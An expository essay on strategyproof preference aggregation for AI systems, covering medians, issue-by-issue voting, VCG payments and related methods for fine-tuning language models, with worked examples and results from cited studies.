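For example, suppose one person gains 10 from answer X compared with answer Y, and nine people gain 1 each from Y compared with X. If we count everyone's worse answer as 0, X is worth 10 in total and Y is worth 9. Random dictatorship picks Y nine times out of ten, so it averages 9.1, or 91% of the best possible total. But this score depends on what we count as 0. A coin toss between the answers would average 9.5, and if we measure from there instead, X is worth 0.5 and random dictatorship is worth −0.4.

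Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated utilities from people's choices in four datasets to see how large the losses are with real preferences. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, Community Alignment, annotators chose between language model responses. In the third, 19 people involved with a food charity chose which recipients should get donated food. In the fourth, an online experiment called Moral Machine, people chose whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident.

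The table shows how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal chances loses, as a share of the best achievable welfare. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, averaged over the questions. It is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they always split evenly.

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
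| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food rescue | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The order makes sense because the loss should grow as the margin shrinks. If every question mattered equally and the majority always had the better answer, the loss would be 1 minus the margin, because each person in the minority cancels one in the majority. That would be 34% for kidneys and 59% for Moral Machine. The actual losses are smaller in all four datasets, so people tended to agree more on the questions where more welfare was at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find the pattern that produces the worst case, in which a few people with very strong preferences oppose a large majority with weak ones.

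These losses are well short of the worst case but not small. They are also averages, and in the Community Alignment data some annotators would be worse off under the random dictatorship than with answers chosen at random, although this was also true of the model that maximised total welfare. When Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed that people choose very consistently, welfare varied less from person to person under the random dictatorship than under standard RLHF or the welfare-maximising model.

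Every question in these datasets has only two options, so no single question can have a compromise that is everyone's second choice. This evidence therefore includes no case like that of the ten people who would all have been happy with 0.99. An agent that writes its own answers or plans could meet such cases more often.

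## Medians and issue-by-issue voting

A random dictatorship misses compromises because it uses only one person's preferences at a time. If the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, a deterministic rule can pick a compromise without giving anyone a reason to lie.

### Why the median works on a line

Suppose five people share an AI assistant that writes them a weekly summary, and their preferred lengths are 2, 3, 4, 8 and 13 pages. If the assistant takes the average, they get 6 pages. The person who wants 8 pages can get them by asking for 18, the same kind of exaggeration that succeeded against averaged demonstrations.

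If the assistant takes the median, the middle number, the summary is 4 pages long. The person who wants 8 pages can't raise the median by asking for 18, because they are already one of the two people above it. They can change the result only by asking for fewer than 4 pages, which would make the summary shorter. Similarly, people below the median can only make the summary longer, and the person at the median already has the length they want.

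This argument requires single-peaked preferences, which means that each person has one favourite point on the line and prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. How they compare options on opposite sides doesn't matter. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black with introducing these preferences in 1948 and showing that the median is strategyproof. With an odd number of people, the median also wins a majority vote against every other option. For example, the three people who want 4 pages or fewer would vote against a proposal for 5.

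But suppose the person who wants 8 pages would rather have 3 than 4, because they think 4 is too long to skim and too short to be useful. They can get 3 by asking for it instead of 8. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that median rules are no longer strategyproof when people may rank the options in any way that has a single favourite. Fickinger and colleagues set this approach aside because rewards in real tasks can have many peaks. The designer also has to fix the order of the options in advance. If the AI worked out the order from people's reports, a false report could change it, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out.

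The median maximises social welfare if everyone loses the same amount for each page away from their ideal. Going from 4 pages to 5 brings two people a page closer to their ideal and takes three a page further away. If the person who wants 13 pages cares far more than the others, a longer summary might be better overall, but the assistant can't know this because people report only their favourite lengths.

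### Other strategyproof rules on a line

Moulin worked out which other rules are possible when each of n people reports a favourite in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). If a strategyproof rule treats everyone equally and never picks an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it must take the median of the n reports together with n − 1 ballots that the designer fixes beforehand.

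With two people and a thermostat that goes from 18 to 22 degrees, there is one fixed ballot. If it is at 18, the median of the three numbers is always the lower of the two favourites, which is the rule from the earlier thermostat example. If it is at 20, the agent picks 20 when one favourite is above 20 and the other is below. When both favourites are on the same side of 20, the agent picks the one closer to 20. Moulin assumed a continuous line, but Weymark proved versions of the result for any set of points on a line in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011), which covers a thermostat with only a few settings.

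A designer can also give some people more power than others. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives the formula for these generalised median voter schemes:

outcome = the minimum, over all groups S, of max(highest favourite in S, β_S)

Each group S of principals has a fixed number β_S. This number is the top of the range for the empty group and the bottom for the group of all principals, and adding members to a group never raises it. If everyone in S wants β_S or less, they can keep the outcome at or below β_S.

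For example, let the range be 18 to 24 degrees, with a β of 19 for principal 1 alone and 22 for principal 2 alone. If principal 1 wants 18 and principal 2 wants 24, the outcome is 19. If they swap favourites, the outcome is 22. Both outcomes are closer to principal 1's favourite, but principal 1 isn't a dictator.

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) showed in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* that how far preferences can depart from single-peakedness before a generalized median voter scheme stops being strategyproof depends on how the scheme distributes power. At one extreme, a dictatorship remains strategyproof whatever people's preferences are.

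### Why a second dimension is harder

Suppose three principals need a report with two parts, background and analysis. Principal 1 wants 5 pages of each, Principal 2 wants 8 pages of background and no analysis, and Principal 3 wants 8 pages of background and 10 of analysis. If the agent takes the median for each part, the report has 8 pages of background and 5 of analysis.

Principal 1 can't change the 8 pages of background, since both other principals want 8. But if principal 1 mainly cares that the whole report is 10 pages long, they can ask for 2 pages of analysis instead of 5. The medians are then 8 and 2, which add up to 10. Principal 1 gains by lying because the amount of analysis they want depends on the amount of background they get.

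*Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) extended single-peakedness to several dimensions in a way that excludes such preferences. For any option, a person must like everything else in the smallest box containing both that option and their favourite better than that option. Principal 1's preferences violate this condition because the box between (8, 2) and their favourite, (5, 5), contains (8, 5), which they like less than (8, 2).

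The three economists proved that, under this condition, every strategyproof rule that can produce every outcome is a generalised median voter scheme, which applies a median rule to each dimension separately. Conversely, if people's preferences in one dimension don't depend on the others, a rule that is strategyproof in each dimension is strategyproof overall, as *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) states.

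Without such a condition, the impossibility result applies again. Zhou (1991) proved in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* that if all continuous and convex preferences are allowed and the decision has more than one dimension, every strategyproof mechanism is dictatorial. Convexity means roughly that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. This seems a mild requirement, and principal 1 can easily satisfy it. In one dimension, convex preferences with a single favourite are essentially the same as single-peaked ones, and Barberà and Jackson note in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* that many strategyproof rules exist in that case.

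Taking the median on each issue can also produce an option that isn't feasible. Suppose an agent can work at most 10 hours a week on three tasks, and three people want it to divide its time as (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). The median for each task is 5 hours, so the total is 15 hours, which exceeds the limit. This can't happen if the feasible options form a box, because any combination of feasible values is then feasible too.

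Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, studied feasible sets of other shapes, assuming that everyone's favourite is feasible. A strategyproof rule must still be a generalised median voter scheme, but the designer has to coordinate the rules for the different dimensions so that they never produce an infeasible combination. Non-dictatorial strategyproof rules exist for essentially all of these shapes, but for some shapes every such rule gives certain people a great deal of power.

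### A median rule for preference labels

Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians to train language models on preference labels. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses the same model as their earlier examples, with k annotators and d features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed labels most probable. The algorithm has these steps:

1. For each annotator i, compute the MLE θ̂ᵢ from that person's n labels, using the Bradley-Terry model.
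2. Build a confidence set Cᵢ around the estimate. It contains every θ for which √((θ̂ᵢ − θ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θ)) is at most about √((d + log(k/δ))/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights behind each annotator's labels lie in that annotator's set.
3. Pick one set of weights from each Cᵢ and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible choice of weights, and collect the results in a set of medians.
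4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever weights in the set of medians are worst for it.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The matrix Σᵢ records how much the two answers in annotator i's comparisons differed in each feature and combination of features. The confidence set is narrow in directions the comparisons tested well and wide in directions they barely tested. The fourth step is the pessimistic one. It prevents the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because of an estimation error.

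The algorithm's honesty guarantee depends on an assumption about what the AI can do. Each policy gives every feature an average value over the queries. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the averages the AI can achieve fill a box, for example from −1 to 1 in every feature, so raising one feature's average never requires lowering another's.

When the possible feature values form a box, the best policy for given weights sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, so only the signs of the median weights matter. With an odd number of annotators, a median weight is positive exactly when most annotators have a positive weight. If the AI had everyone's exact weights, the algorithm would therefore amount to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Such votes are strategyproof, and exaggerating a weight without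 changing its sign has no effect.

### How honest, and how good for welfare

Because the AI has to estimate weights from labels, an annotator can gain slightly by exaggerating. Suppose the only feature is formality, which the AI can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Annotator 2 clearly dislikes formality and annotator 3 clearly likes it. Annotator 1 has a weight of 0.1, and the AI's confidence interval for that weight runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Since annotator 1 is in the middle, this interval is also the set of medians. In the worst case, full formality is worth −0.1 and full informality is worth −0.3, so the AI chooses 0, which is worth nothing to annotator 1.

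If annotator 1 labels as though the weight were 0.5, the interval becomes 0.3 to 0.7. The AI then chooses full formality, and annotator 1 gains 0.1. This kind of lie works only when an honest interval contains zero. In that case, neither the true weight nor the gain can exceed the interval's width. More labels make the interval narrower, which reduces the largest possible gain.

The general bound follows the same pattern. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i gains no more from lying than

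c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant. To halve this bound, an annotator has to give four times as many labels. The coverage coefficient κᵢ is large if the AI could adopt some policy whose features annotator i's comparisons barely tested. If the answers in each comparison differ by only 0.1 in formality instead of 1, κᵢ is ten times as large, and the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many labels. Annotators can't affect κᵢ with their labels, because it depends only on which pairs they see.

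The constant c can also be large, since it grows exponentially with the largest reward an answer can have. It grows this way because people with strong preferences label so consistently that their labels give little information about exactly how strong those preferences are. Raising the maximum reward from 1 to 5 makes c about 30 times as large.

The second bound is for welfare. If everyone is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ, average welfare per annotator falls short of the best achievable by at most

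c · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*,

where κ* measures how well the least informative annotator's comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if annotators exaggerate without changing any signs, since this only makes the signs easier to detect.

As the number of annotators grows, the first term shrinks but the second grows. Ignoring logarithms, if there are ten times as many annotators, each must give a hundred times as many labels to keep the second term constant, so the developer needs a thousand times as many labels in total.

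Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with enough annotators and labels, the algorithm approaches the best possible welfare. Their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of annotators grows. This is true if people's weights are symmetric around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators have a weight of −0.1 on formality and 40% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so full formality would be best. With many annotators, the median stays at −0.1, so the AI writes as informally as it can, and average welfare is −0.34 instead of 0.34.

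Where the welfare bound holds, it doesn't conflict with the earlier result that a strategyproof method may deliver only 1/k of the best achievable welfare. In that result's proof, each answer has its own feature. The probabilities of the AI's answers must add up to 1, so the AI can't raise all the features at once, and the achievable averages don't form a box.

### What goes wrong without the box

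In the earlier example, answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0). An AI that chooses between them can achieve only average features on the line segment between them. Suppose three annotators have weights (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (2, 0.6), and the AI knows the reported weights exactly.

| | Median weights | Value of a at the medians | Value of b at the medians | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
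| Everyone is honest | (1, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.75 | a |
| Annotator 1 reports (3, 0) | (2, 0.6) | 1.30 | 1.50 | b |

The lie raises annotator 1's utility from 0.5 to 0.75. It doesn't change the sign of any weight, so it would have had no effect in a box. Here, though, the AI must give up 0.5 of the second feature to gain 0.25 of the first, so it chooses b whenever the first median is more than twice the second. The sizes of the medians therefore matter as well as their signs.

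If the AI could achieve every combination with the first feature between 1/2 and 3/4 and the second between 0 and 1/2, it would choose (3/4, 1/2) after either report. Annotator 1 would then get 0.75 without lying.

This lie does no harm overall, since annotator 2 loses 0.375 and the other two gain a total of 0.45. But the rule is no longer strategyproof, and collecting more labels would not fix that. The box is a strong assumption for language models, whose features often conflict. For example, a longer answer usually takes more time to read, and a more cautious one may be less direct.

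### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues also use weighted features, but they don't need the features to vary independently. The model's impact ψ, described earlier, is the average over queries of α(p − ½), where α is the first answer's features minus the second's and p is the probability that the model gives the first answer. A principal with weights θ has welfare θ·ψ.

Each query can contribute anything from −½α to ½α, regardless of the other queries. The achievable impacts therefore form a zonotope, the shape made by adding line segments together. The zonotope is a box when the answers to each query differ in only one feature. In general, the features may not vary independently, but the AI can still decide each query separately.

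This makes it possible to vote on every query. The AI uses each principal's reported weights to work out which answer that person prefers, and counts this as a vote of +1 for the first answer or −1 for the second. A function f then turns the votes into a number from −1 to 1, and the AI gives the first answer with probability (1 + f)/2. The designer can choose a different function for each query, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and the AI always gives an answer that everyone votes for. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this voting by issues.

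Majority voting fits this description, and so does requiring two thirds of the votes for one of the answers. If f is the average vote, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship.

These mechanisms are strategyproof because reporting the true weights casts a principal's best vote on every query at once. A principal's welfare can be written as the average over queries of ½ · f · (α·θ). If α·θ is positive, the principal prefers the first answer and wants f to be as high as possible, so a vote of +1 is best. If α·θ is negative, a vote of −1 is best. A vote on one query affects only that query, so the principal can't gain on one query by giving up a vote on another.

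In the example with answers a and b, annotators 1 and 3 prefer b, so b wins a majority vote. Annotator 1 gets b without exaggerating, and annotator 2 can't prevent it.

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) considers voters who can choose any subset of a list of objects, as when a club decides which candidates to admit. If the value of each object doesn't depend on which others are chosen, a strategyproof rule that lets voters obtain every subset must decide on each object separately. For each object, the rule fixes which groups of voters can get it chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that voting by issues is strategyproof in their setting, but they don't rule out other strategyproof mechanisms.

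The restriction to two answers is essential. Three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are worth θ₁, θ₂ and 0 to a principal with weights (θ₁, θ₂), so principals can rank them in any order, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to that one query. A chatbot that composes its own answers has far more than two to choose from, so a developer who wants to use voting by issues must first narrow each decision to two answers without using the principals' reports.

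### What the votes ignore

Voting by issues gives a slight preference as much weight as a strong one, which can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people face three queries. The table shows how much each person gains if the AI gives the first answer to a query instead of the second.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Person 2 | 1 | −5 | 1 | −3 |
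| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | −5 | −3 |

The first answer wins every query by two votes to one, yet everyone would be better off by 3 if the AI always gave the second. The median algorithm has the same weakness. If these numbers are weights on three features that can each vary independently within a fixed range, every median is 1. The AI therefore maximises all three features, although all three people would prefer it to minimise them.

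No deterministic rule solves the problem in general. Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that with more than two dimensions, even when preferences are separable and quite simple, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it never chooses an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Using lotteries can reduce the loss. In the example, if the AI follows a randomly drawn person on each query, it gives the first answer two thirds of the time. Everyone is still worse off than with a coin toss, but by only a third as much as under majority voting.

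### Choosing the features and predicting the queries

Weighted sums can represent nonlinear preferences, because the designer decides what counts as a feature. For example, if people value a patient's first extra year of life more than the tenth, the designer can add the square of the number of years as another feature. The strategyproofness proof still applies.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on their four datasets by adding the square of every feature to the model and comparing how well the models with and without squares predicted choices they hadn't been fitted to. They also calculated how much welfare a welfare-maximising AI would lose by using the simpler model if the model with squares were correct.

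| Dataset | Choices predicted without squares | Choices predicted with squares | Welfare lost by leaving out squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Food rescue | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

Adding the squares clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data. It made predictions worse for food rescue and Moral Machine, because each person had made too few choices to estimate the extra weights. For Community Alignment, more predictions were correct, but the score on a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence got worse.

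The welfare losses are small, but they come from comparing two models, not from comparing either model with what people really want. Both models correctly predicted only about 60% of the Moral Machine choices, where guessing would get half right. For Community Alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe responses with 15 features but don't claim that 15 are enough in practice.

A missing feature can also bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose length is the only feature, and a user wants long answers about medicine but short ones about the weather. The user's single weight on length determines their vote on both topics, so one of the votes must be wrong. The best report again depends on what the other principals report. The user should report a positive weight if the others are evenly split on medicine, but a negative weight may be better if they are evenly split on the weather.

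Features let the AI predict how people would vote on new queries. Without features, people would have to vote on each query themselves, and nobody can vote on millions of queries, most of which don't exist yet. The predictions come from estimated weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the estimation out of their analysis. An error in the weights most easily flips a predicted vote when the person is nearly indifferent and so has little to lose.

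The developer may also need to know which queries the AI will receive. This information isn't needed if the AI stores everyone's weights and holds a majority vote on each query. But if the developer builds the result into a single model, as with random dictatorship, the model matches the votes only in its average impact over an expected mix of queries. If users ask about medicine more often than the developer expected, the average impact changes and may no longer correspond to any vote, in which case the proof that honesty is best no longer applies.

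## Payments that make honesty pay

Medians and issue-by-issue votes don't depend on how strongly anyone feels, so people have no reason to exaggerate. If the principals can pay money, an agent can take the strength of their feelings into account and still get honest reports.

### Paying for the effect on others

The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms* (Milgrom, 2012) traces it to Vickrey's 1961 study of bidders who compete to buy or sell goods, and to later work by Clarke and Groves on groups deciding whether to carry out a public project such as a bridge.

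VCG assumes quasi-linear utility, so a person's utility is the value of the outcome to them, measured in money, minus what they pay. The agent asks everyone how much each option is worth to them and picks the option with the highest total reported value. It then charges each person the loss that their report causes the others.

In the holiday example, option b wins if both principals are honest. Without principal 1, the agent would pick c, which is worth 1 to principal 2, while b is worth 0.7. Principal 1 therefore pays the difference, 0.3. The table shows what principal 1 can get with different reports.

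| Principal 1's report | Choice | Value to principal 1 | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 for b | a | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 for everything | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lie that worked in the original example now costs more than it gains. Principal 2 pays 0.4 for b and also nets 0.3. Getting c would cost them 1, its full value to them, and so net 0, while a would be free but worth only 0.2.

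Honesty is best in general because each person's net utility is the chosen option's value to them, plus its reported value to the others, minus an amount that their own report can't change. If they report honestly, the agent chooses the option that maximises this sum.

### Why this doesn't contradict the theorem

With payments, an outcome consists of an option and what each person pays. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when people may rank the outcomes in any order, but nobody with quasi-linear utility prefers paying 5 for option b to getting it for free. Quasi-linearity also means that the extra amount someone would pay for option a instead of b doesn't depend on how much they are already paying.

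A tight budget breaks this second condition. Suppose principal 1 has only 0.5 to spend. If principal 2 reports values of 0.55, 0.9 and 1 for a, b and c, then a costs principal 1 0.45 and b costs 0.1. Principal 1 prefers a at these prices, and to get it they must report a value for a that is more than 0.35 above the value they report for b. If principal 2 instead reports 0.4, 0.7 and 1, a costs 0.6 and b costs 0.3. Principal 1 can't afford a and wants b, so the gap they report must be less than 0.3, which means no single report is best in both cases.

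Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, prove that more elaborate payments don't solve this problem. Suppose there are at least three options and everyone may have any quasi-linear preferences. Suppose also that, for all but one person, the possible preferences include at least one where the extra amount they would pay for one option over another depends on the second option's price. Then a deterministic, strategyproof mechanism must be a fixed-price dictatorship, in which one person picks their favourite option from a fixed price list, if it can produce every option, never pays anyone, and never leaves an honest person worse off than if they got their least favourite option for free.

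A second theorem drops the last two requirements and again leaves only fixed-price dictatorships. It covers people for whom money can matter slightly more under one option than under another. The difference can be as small as you like, so exact strategyproofness depends on money mattering equally under every option, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real people. The theorem doesn't show that small departures from this assumption create large gains from lying.

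### Which rules payments can support

The economist Kevin Roberts worked out in 1979 which rules can be made strategyproof with payments when there are at least three options, people may have any values, and every option can win. The rule must pick the option x with the highest

k₁v₁(x) + … + kₙvₙ(x) + C(x),

where vᵢ(x) is person i's value for x. The designer fixes the weights kᵢ and the constants C(x) in advance. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) calls these rules affine maximisers. A designer can give some people more weight or favour some options, and a dictatorship is the case in which only one weight is positive.

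Maximising the utility of the worst-off person isn't an affine maximiser, and payments can't make people report honestly under it. Suppose principal 2 values option x at 3 and option y at 5. If principal 1 values them at 6 and 4, the rule picks y, because the worst-off person gets 4 instead of 3. If principal 1 values them at 2 and 1, it picks x. In the first case, principal 1 would pay up to 2 extra for x, so x must cost at least 2 more than y to stop them from pretending to be in the second case. But in the second case they would pay only 1 extra for x, so they would lie to get y, and no price difference keeps them honest in both cases.

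### Keeping the money in the group

In the holiday example, the principals pay a total of 0.7. If that money leaves the group, each of them nets 0.3. Under a random dictatorship, they pay nothing and get 0.5 and 0.6 on average, so both would prefer it to VCG.

Returning the money to the principals can bring back the incentive to lie. If the agent splits it equally between the two principals, an honest principal 1 ends up with 0.65. But if principal 1 reports 0.51 for b instead of 0.6, b still wins and principal 2 pays 0.49 instead of 0.4. Principal 1 gets half of the increase and ends up with 0.695.

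In 1979, Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed the expected-externality mechanism, which keeps all the money in the group. Each person receives the value the others can expect to get given that person's report, and the others provide the money. The expectation is based on what everybody believes about the others' preferences, not on what the others report.

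Suppose principal 2 is equally likely to value a, b and c at 0.2, 0.7 and 1 or at 1, 0.7 and 0.2. If principal 1 is honest, principal 2's expected value is 0.85, and principal 1 receives that amount as a payment. If principal 1 reports 0 for b, principal 2's expected value falls to 0.6, so the payment falls by 0.25. The lie gains principal 1 0.4 half the time, an average of 0.2, so honesty is better. But if principal 1 learns that principal 2 has the first set of values, the lie is certain to gain 0.4, which exceeds the 0.25 lost in payment. The mechanism is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof.

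### Charging groups that share a language model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to groups that train one language model together, such as the departments of a company. Group i reports its size wᵢ and a reward model. Rewards can't be negative, and either their sum or their maximum over all possible responses must be 1. Each member's value for the trained model, vᵢ, is the average reward of its responses. The provider trains the model to maximise

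w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ − D,

where D is a penalty for departing from the original model.

Without payments, exaggeration almost always helps. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group gives every response a positive reward but likes some more than others, some lie serves it better than honesty, whatever the other groups report. The group understates its reward for the response it likes least, and if its rewards must sum to 1, it also overstates its reward for its favourite. The model then gives the group's least-liked response less often. They also prove that honesty is usually not best for groups that give some responses a reward of zero.

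This result is stronger than the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which only establishes that a lie can help in some situation. A small lie usually changes nothing in a vote, but with the usual penalties, even a small change in a reported reward shifts the model's behaviour if, as Sun and colleagues assume, every response keeps some probability after training.

To calculate a group's payment, the provider trains a second model without that group. The group pays the amount by which its presence lowers (the other groups' total value − D). Reporting both size and rewards honestly is then a dominant strategy, and no honest group ends up with less than zero. For common choices of D, any other strategyproof payment differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect.

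The guarantee weakens gradually if the system misreads the reports. If every reward it uses is within ε of the reported one, group i can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its rewards. For a group of five and errors of up to 0.01, that limit is 0.1, compared with a maximum possible value of 5.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with versions of Llama-2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. A group could lie by overstating its size or by distorting its rewards to oppose what the other group wanted. Either lie could get the group a model it valued more, but after payments, no lie left it better off than honest reporting.

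They also simulated a group of 4 that wanted helpful responses, a group of 5 that wanted harmless ones and a group of 3 that wanted humorous ones. The table shows what happened when the first group lied about its size.

| Size the first group reports | Its value | Its payment | Its net utility | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
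| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If the group claims to have 12 members, it gets exactly the model it wants and the others get nothing. The others would have had 6.51 without the group, so the group pays 6.51 for a model worth 4.

### When the AI can't find the best option

Sun and colleagues kept their experiments with language models manageable by choosing from a limited set of blended models. Full training would require an extra run for each group to calculate the payments. It also rarely finds the best possible model, and VCG can stop being strategyproof if the agent finds only a fairly good option.

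For example, suppose the holiday agent saves time by comparing only the options that at least one principal ranks first. If both principals are honest, it compares a with c and picks a. Principal 1 pays 0.8 and nets 0.2. If principal 1 pretends that b is their favourite, the agent compares b with c and picks b. Principal 1 then pays 0.3 and nets 0.3, so they gain 0.1 by lying.

For this reason, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject VCG for language models. In their setting, advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answers. Finding the best model for each question is infeasible, and even finding the single best answer is hard. Their alternative, MOSAIC, works as follows:

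1. A language model writes M candidate answers.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate.
3. The system draws one candidate at random. The probability of drawing y is proportional to exp(r(y)/τ) · π_ref(y)/π_gen(y), where r(y) is the advertisers' total reward, π_ref(y) is the probability that the ordinary chatbot would give y, and π_gen(y) is the probability that the model in the first step would write it. A larger τ keeps the answers closer to the ordinary chatbot's.
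4. The system charges payments based on a method that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987. These payments fit the lottery the system actually uses, so they don't require it to have found the best answer.

Like VCG, MOSAIC optimises exactly, but it does so over a short list of candidates that doesn't depend on the reported rewards. Among all lotteries over the M candidates, the one in the third step is the best trade-off between the advertisers' rewards and staying close to the ordinary chatbot. The holiday agent went wrong because principal 1's report changed its list. One of Sun and colleagues' shortcuts, stopping the extra training run early, also meets the condition that reports can't change the options. Honesty remains the best strategy because the excluded group can't influence that run, although some payments may become negative. Their other shortcut reuses models saved during the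 main run, which every group influences, so it loses the strict guarantee that honesty is best.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions, with two invented advertisers for each and 25 repetitions. When the model that wrote the candidates had short descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum, using about as much computation as five ordinary answers. The user pays nothing and reports nothing, so the user's interests count only through τ, which the platform sets.

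### Learning values from comparisons

VCG requires values in money, but people often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each person's costs from K pairwise comparisons, then calculates VCG payments from the estimates. With high probability, anyone's gain from lying stays within a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

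A simulated electricity market paid households for adjusting their heating and cooling. With 1,000 comparisons per household, when the operator paid each household its estimated costs, a household could gain up to 0.22 by overstating them. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, none of the lies tested gained a household more than 0.03.

Unlike the median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method doesn't require features to vary independently. It does require knowing how consistently people choose, and Landolt and colleagues assume the system has this information. If someone answers twice as consistently as assumed, the system will estimate their costs at twice the true value and calculate the wrong payments.

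### Who can pay, and who can be charged

Payments favour the rich because money is worth less to them. Suppose principal 2 is rich enough to pay three times as much as principal 1 for the same gain in utility. Principal 2 then bids 0.6, 2.1 and 3 for the three options, and c wins with a total of 3, against 2.7 for b. Bidding honestly is still best for both principals, but social welfare is 1 instead of the 1.3 that b would give.

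Under Roberts's theorem, the designer can partly fix this by giving principal 2's bids a weight of one third, which makes b win again. But the designer has to learn from some other source who is rich, because people would have a reason to claim to be poor. Giving everyone the same number of points to spend avoids this problem, but if leftover points are worthless, people have no reason to save them and their utility is no longer quasi-linear.

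Groups can also manipulate VCG by coordinating false reports. Suppose two people share principal 1's values and three share principal 2's. If everyone is honest, b wins and each of the first two nets 0.3. If those two both report 10 for a, then a wins. It would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays anything and each nets 1. One person with two accounts can do the same.

Fickinger and colleagues' objection that no money changes hands is reasonable for public feedback, since a developer can't easily bill anonymous users or volunteers. It applies less to advertisers or departments with budgets, who already pay for services. A developer who hires annotators could also pay each a fixed fee and deduct the VCG charge. The fee doesn't depend on anyone's labels, so it leaves the incentives unchanged. The developer still has to measure each annotator's values in money and work out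 what would have happened without that annotator. Where charging people isn't possible, demonstrations that people can't fake without giving something up can also encourage honesty.

### When an AI agent reports for a person

VCG also assumes that people know what each option is worth to them. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) study cases where people also hold private information about facts that affect everyone, such as what users will find useful. They prove that payments based only on reports can't always produce the best outcome. They instead base payments partly on data that arrive later, such as clicks. Honesty is then each person's best strategy if the others are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

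A language model that reports for a person can rank the same options differently under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) presents a proof that VCG fails for such agents under some prompts. But the proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so agents are rewarded for harming the others. In the holiday example, principal 1 would receive 0.3 for getting b and 0.8 for getting a. Lying would then be profitable even for a person whose preferences never change.

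With the correct sign, the lie in the proof is no longer profitable. It would benefit the agent only if the other people preferred the second outcome by more than the agent prefers the first. But then the second outcome would have the higher total value, and VCG would have picked it after an honest report. VCG is still strategyproof if we take an agent's values under its actual prompt as its true values.

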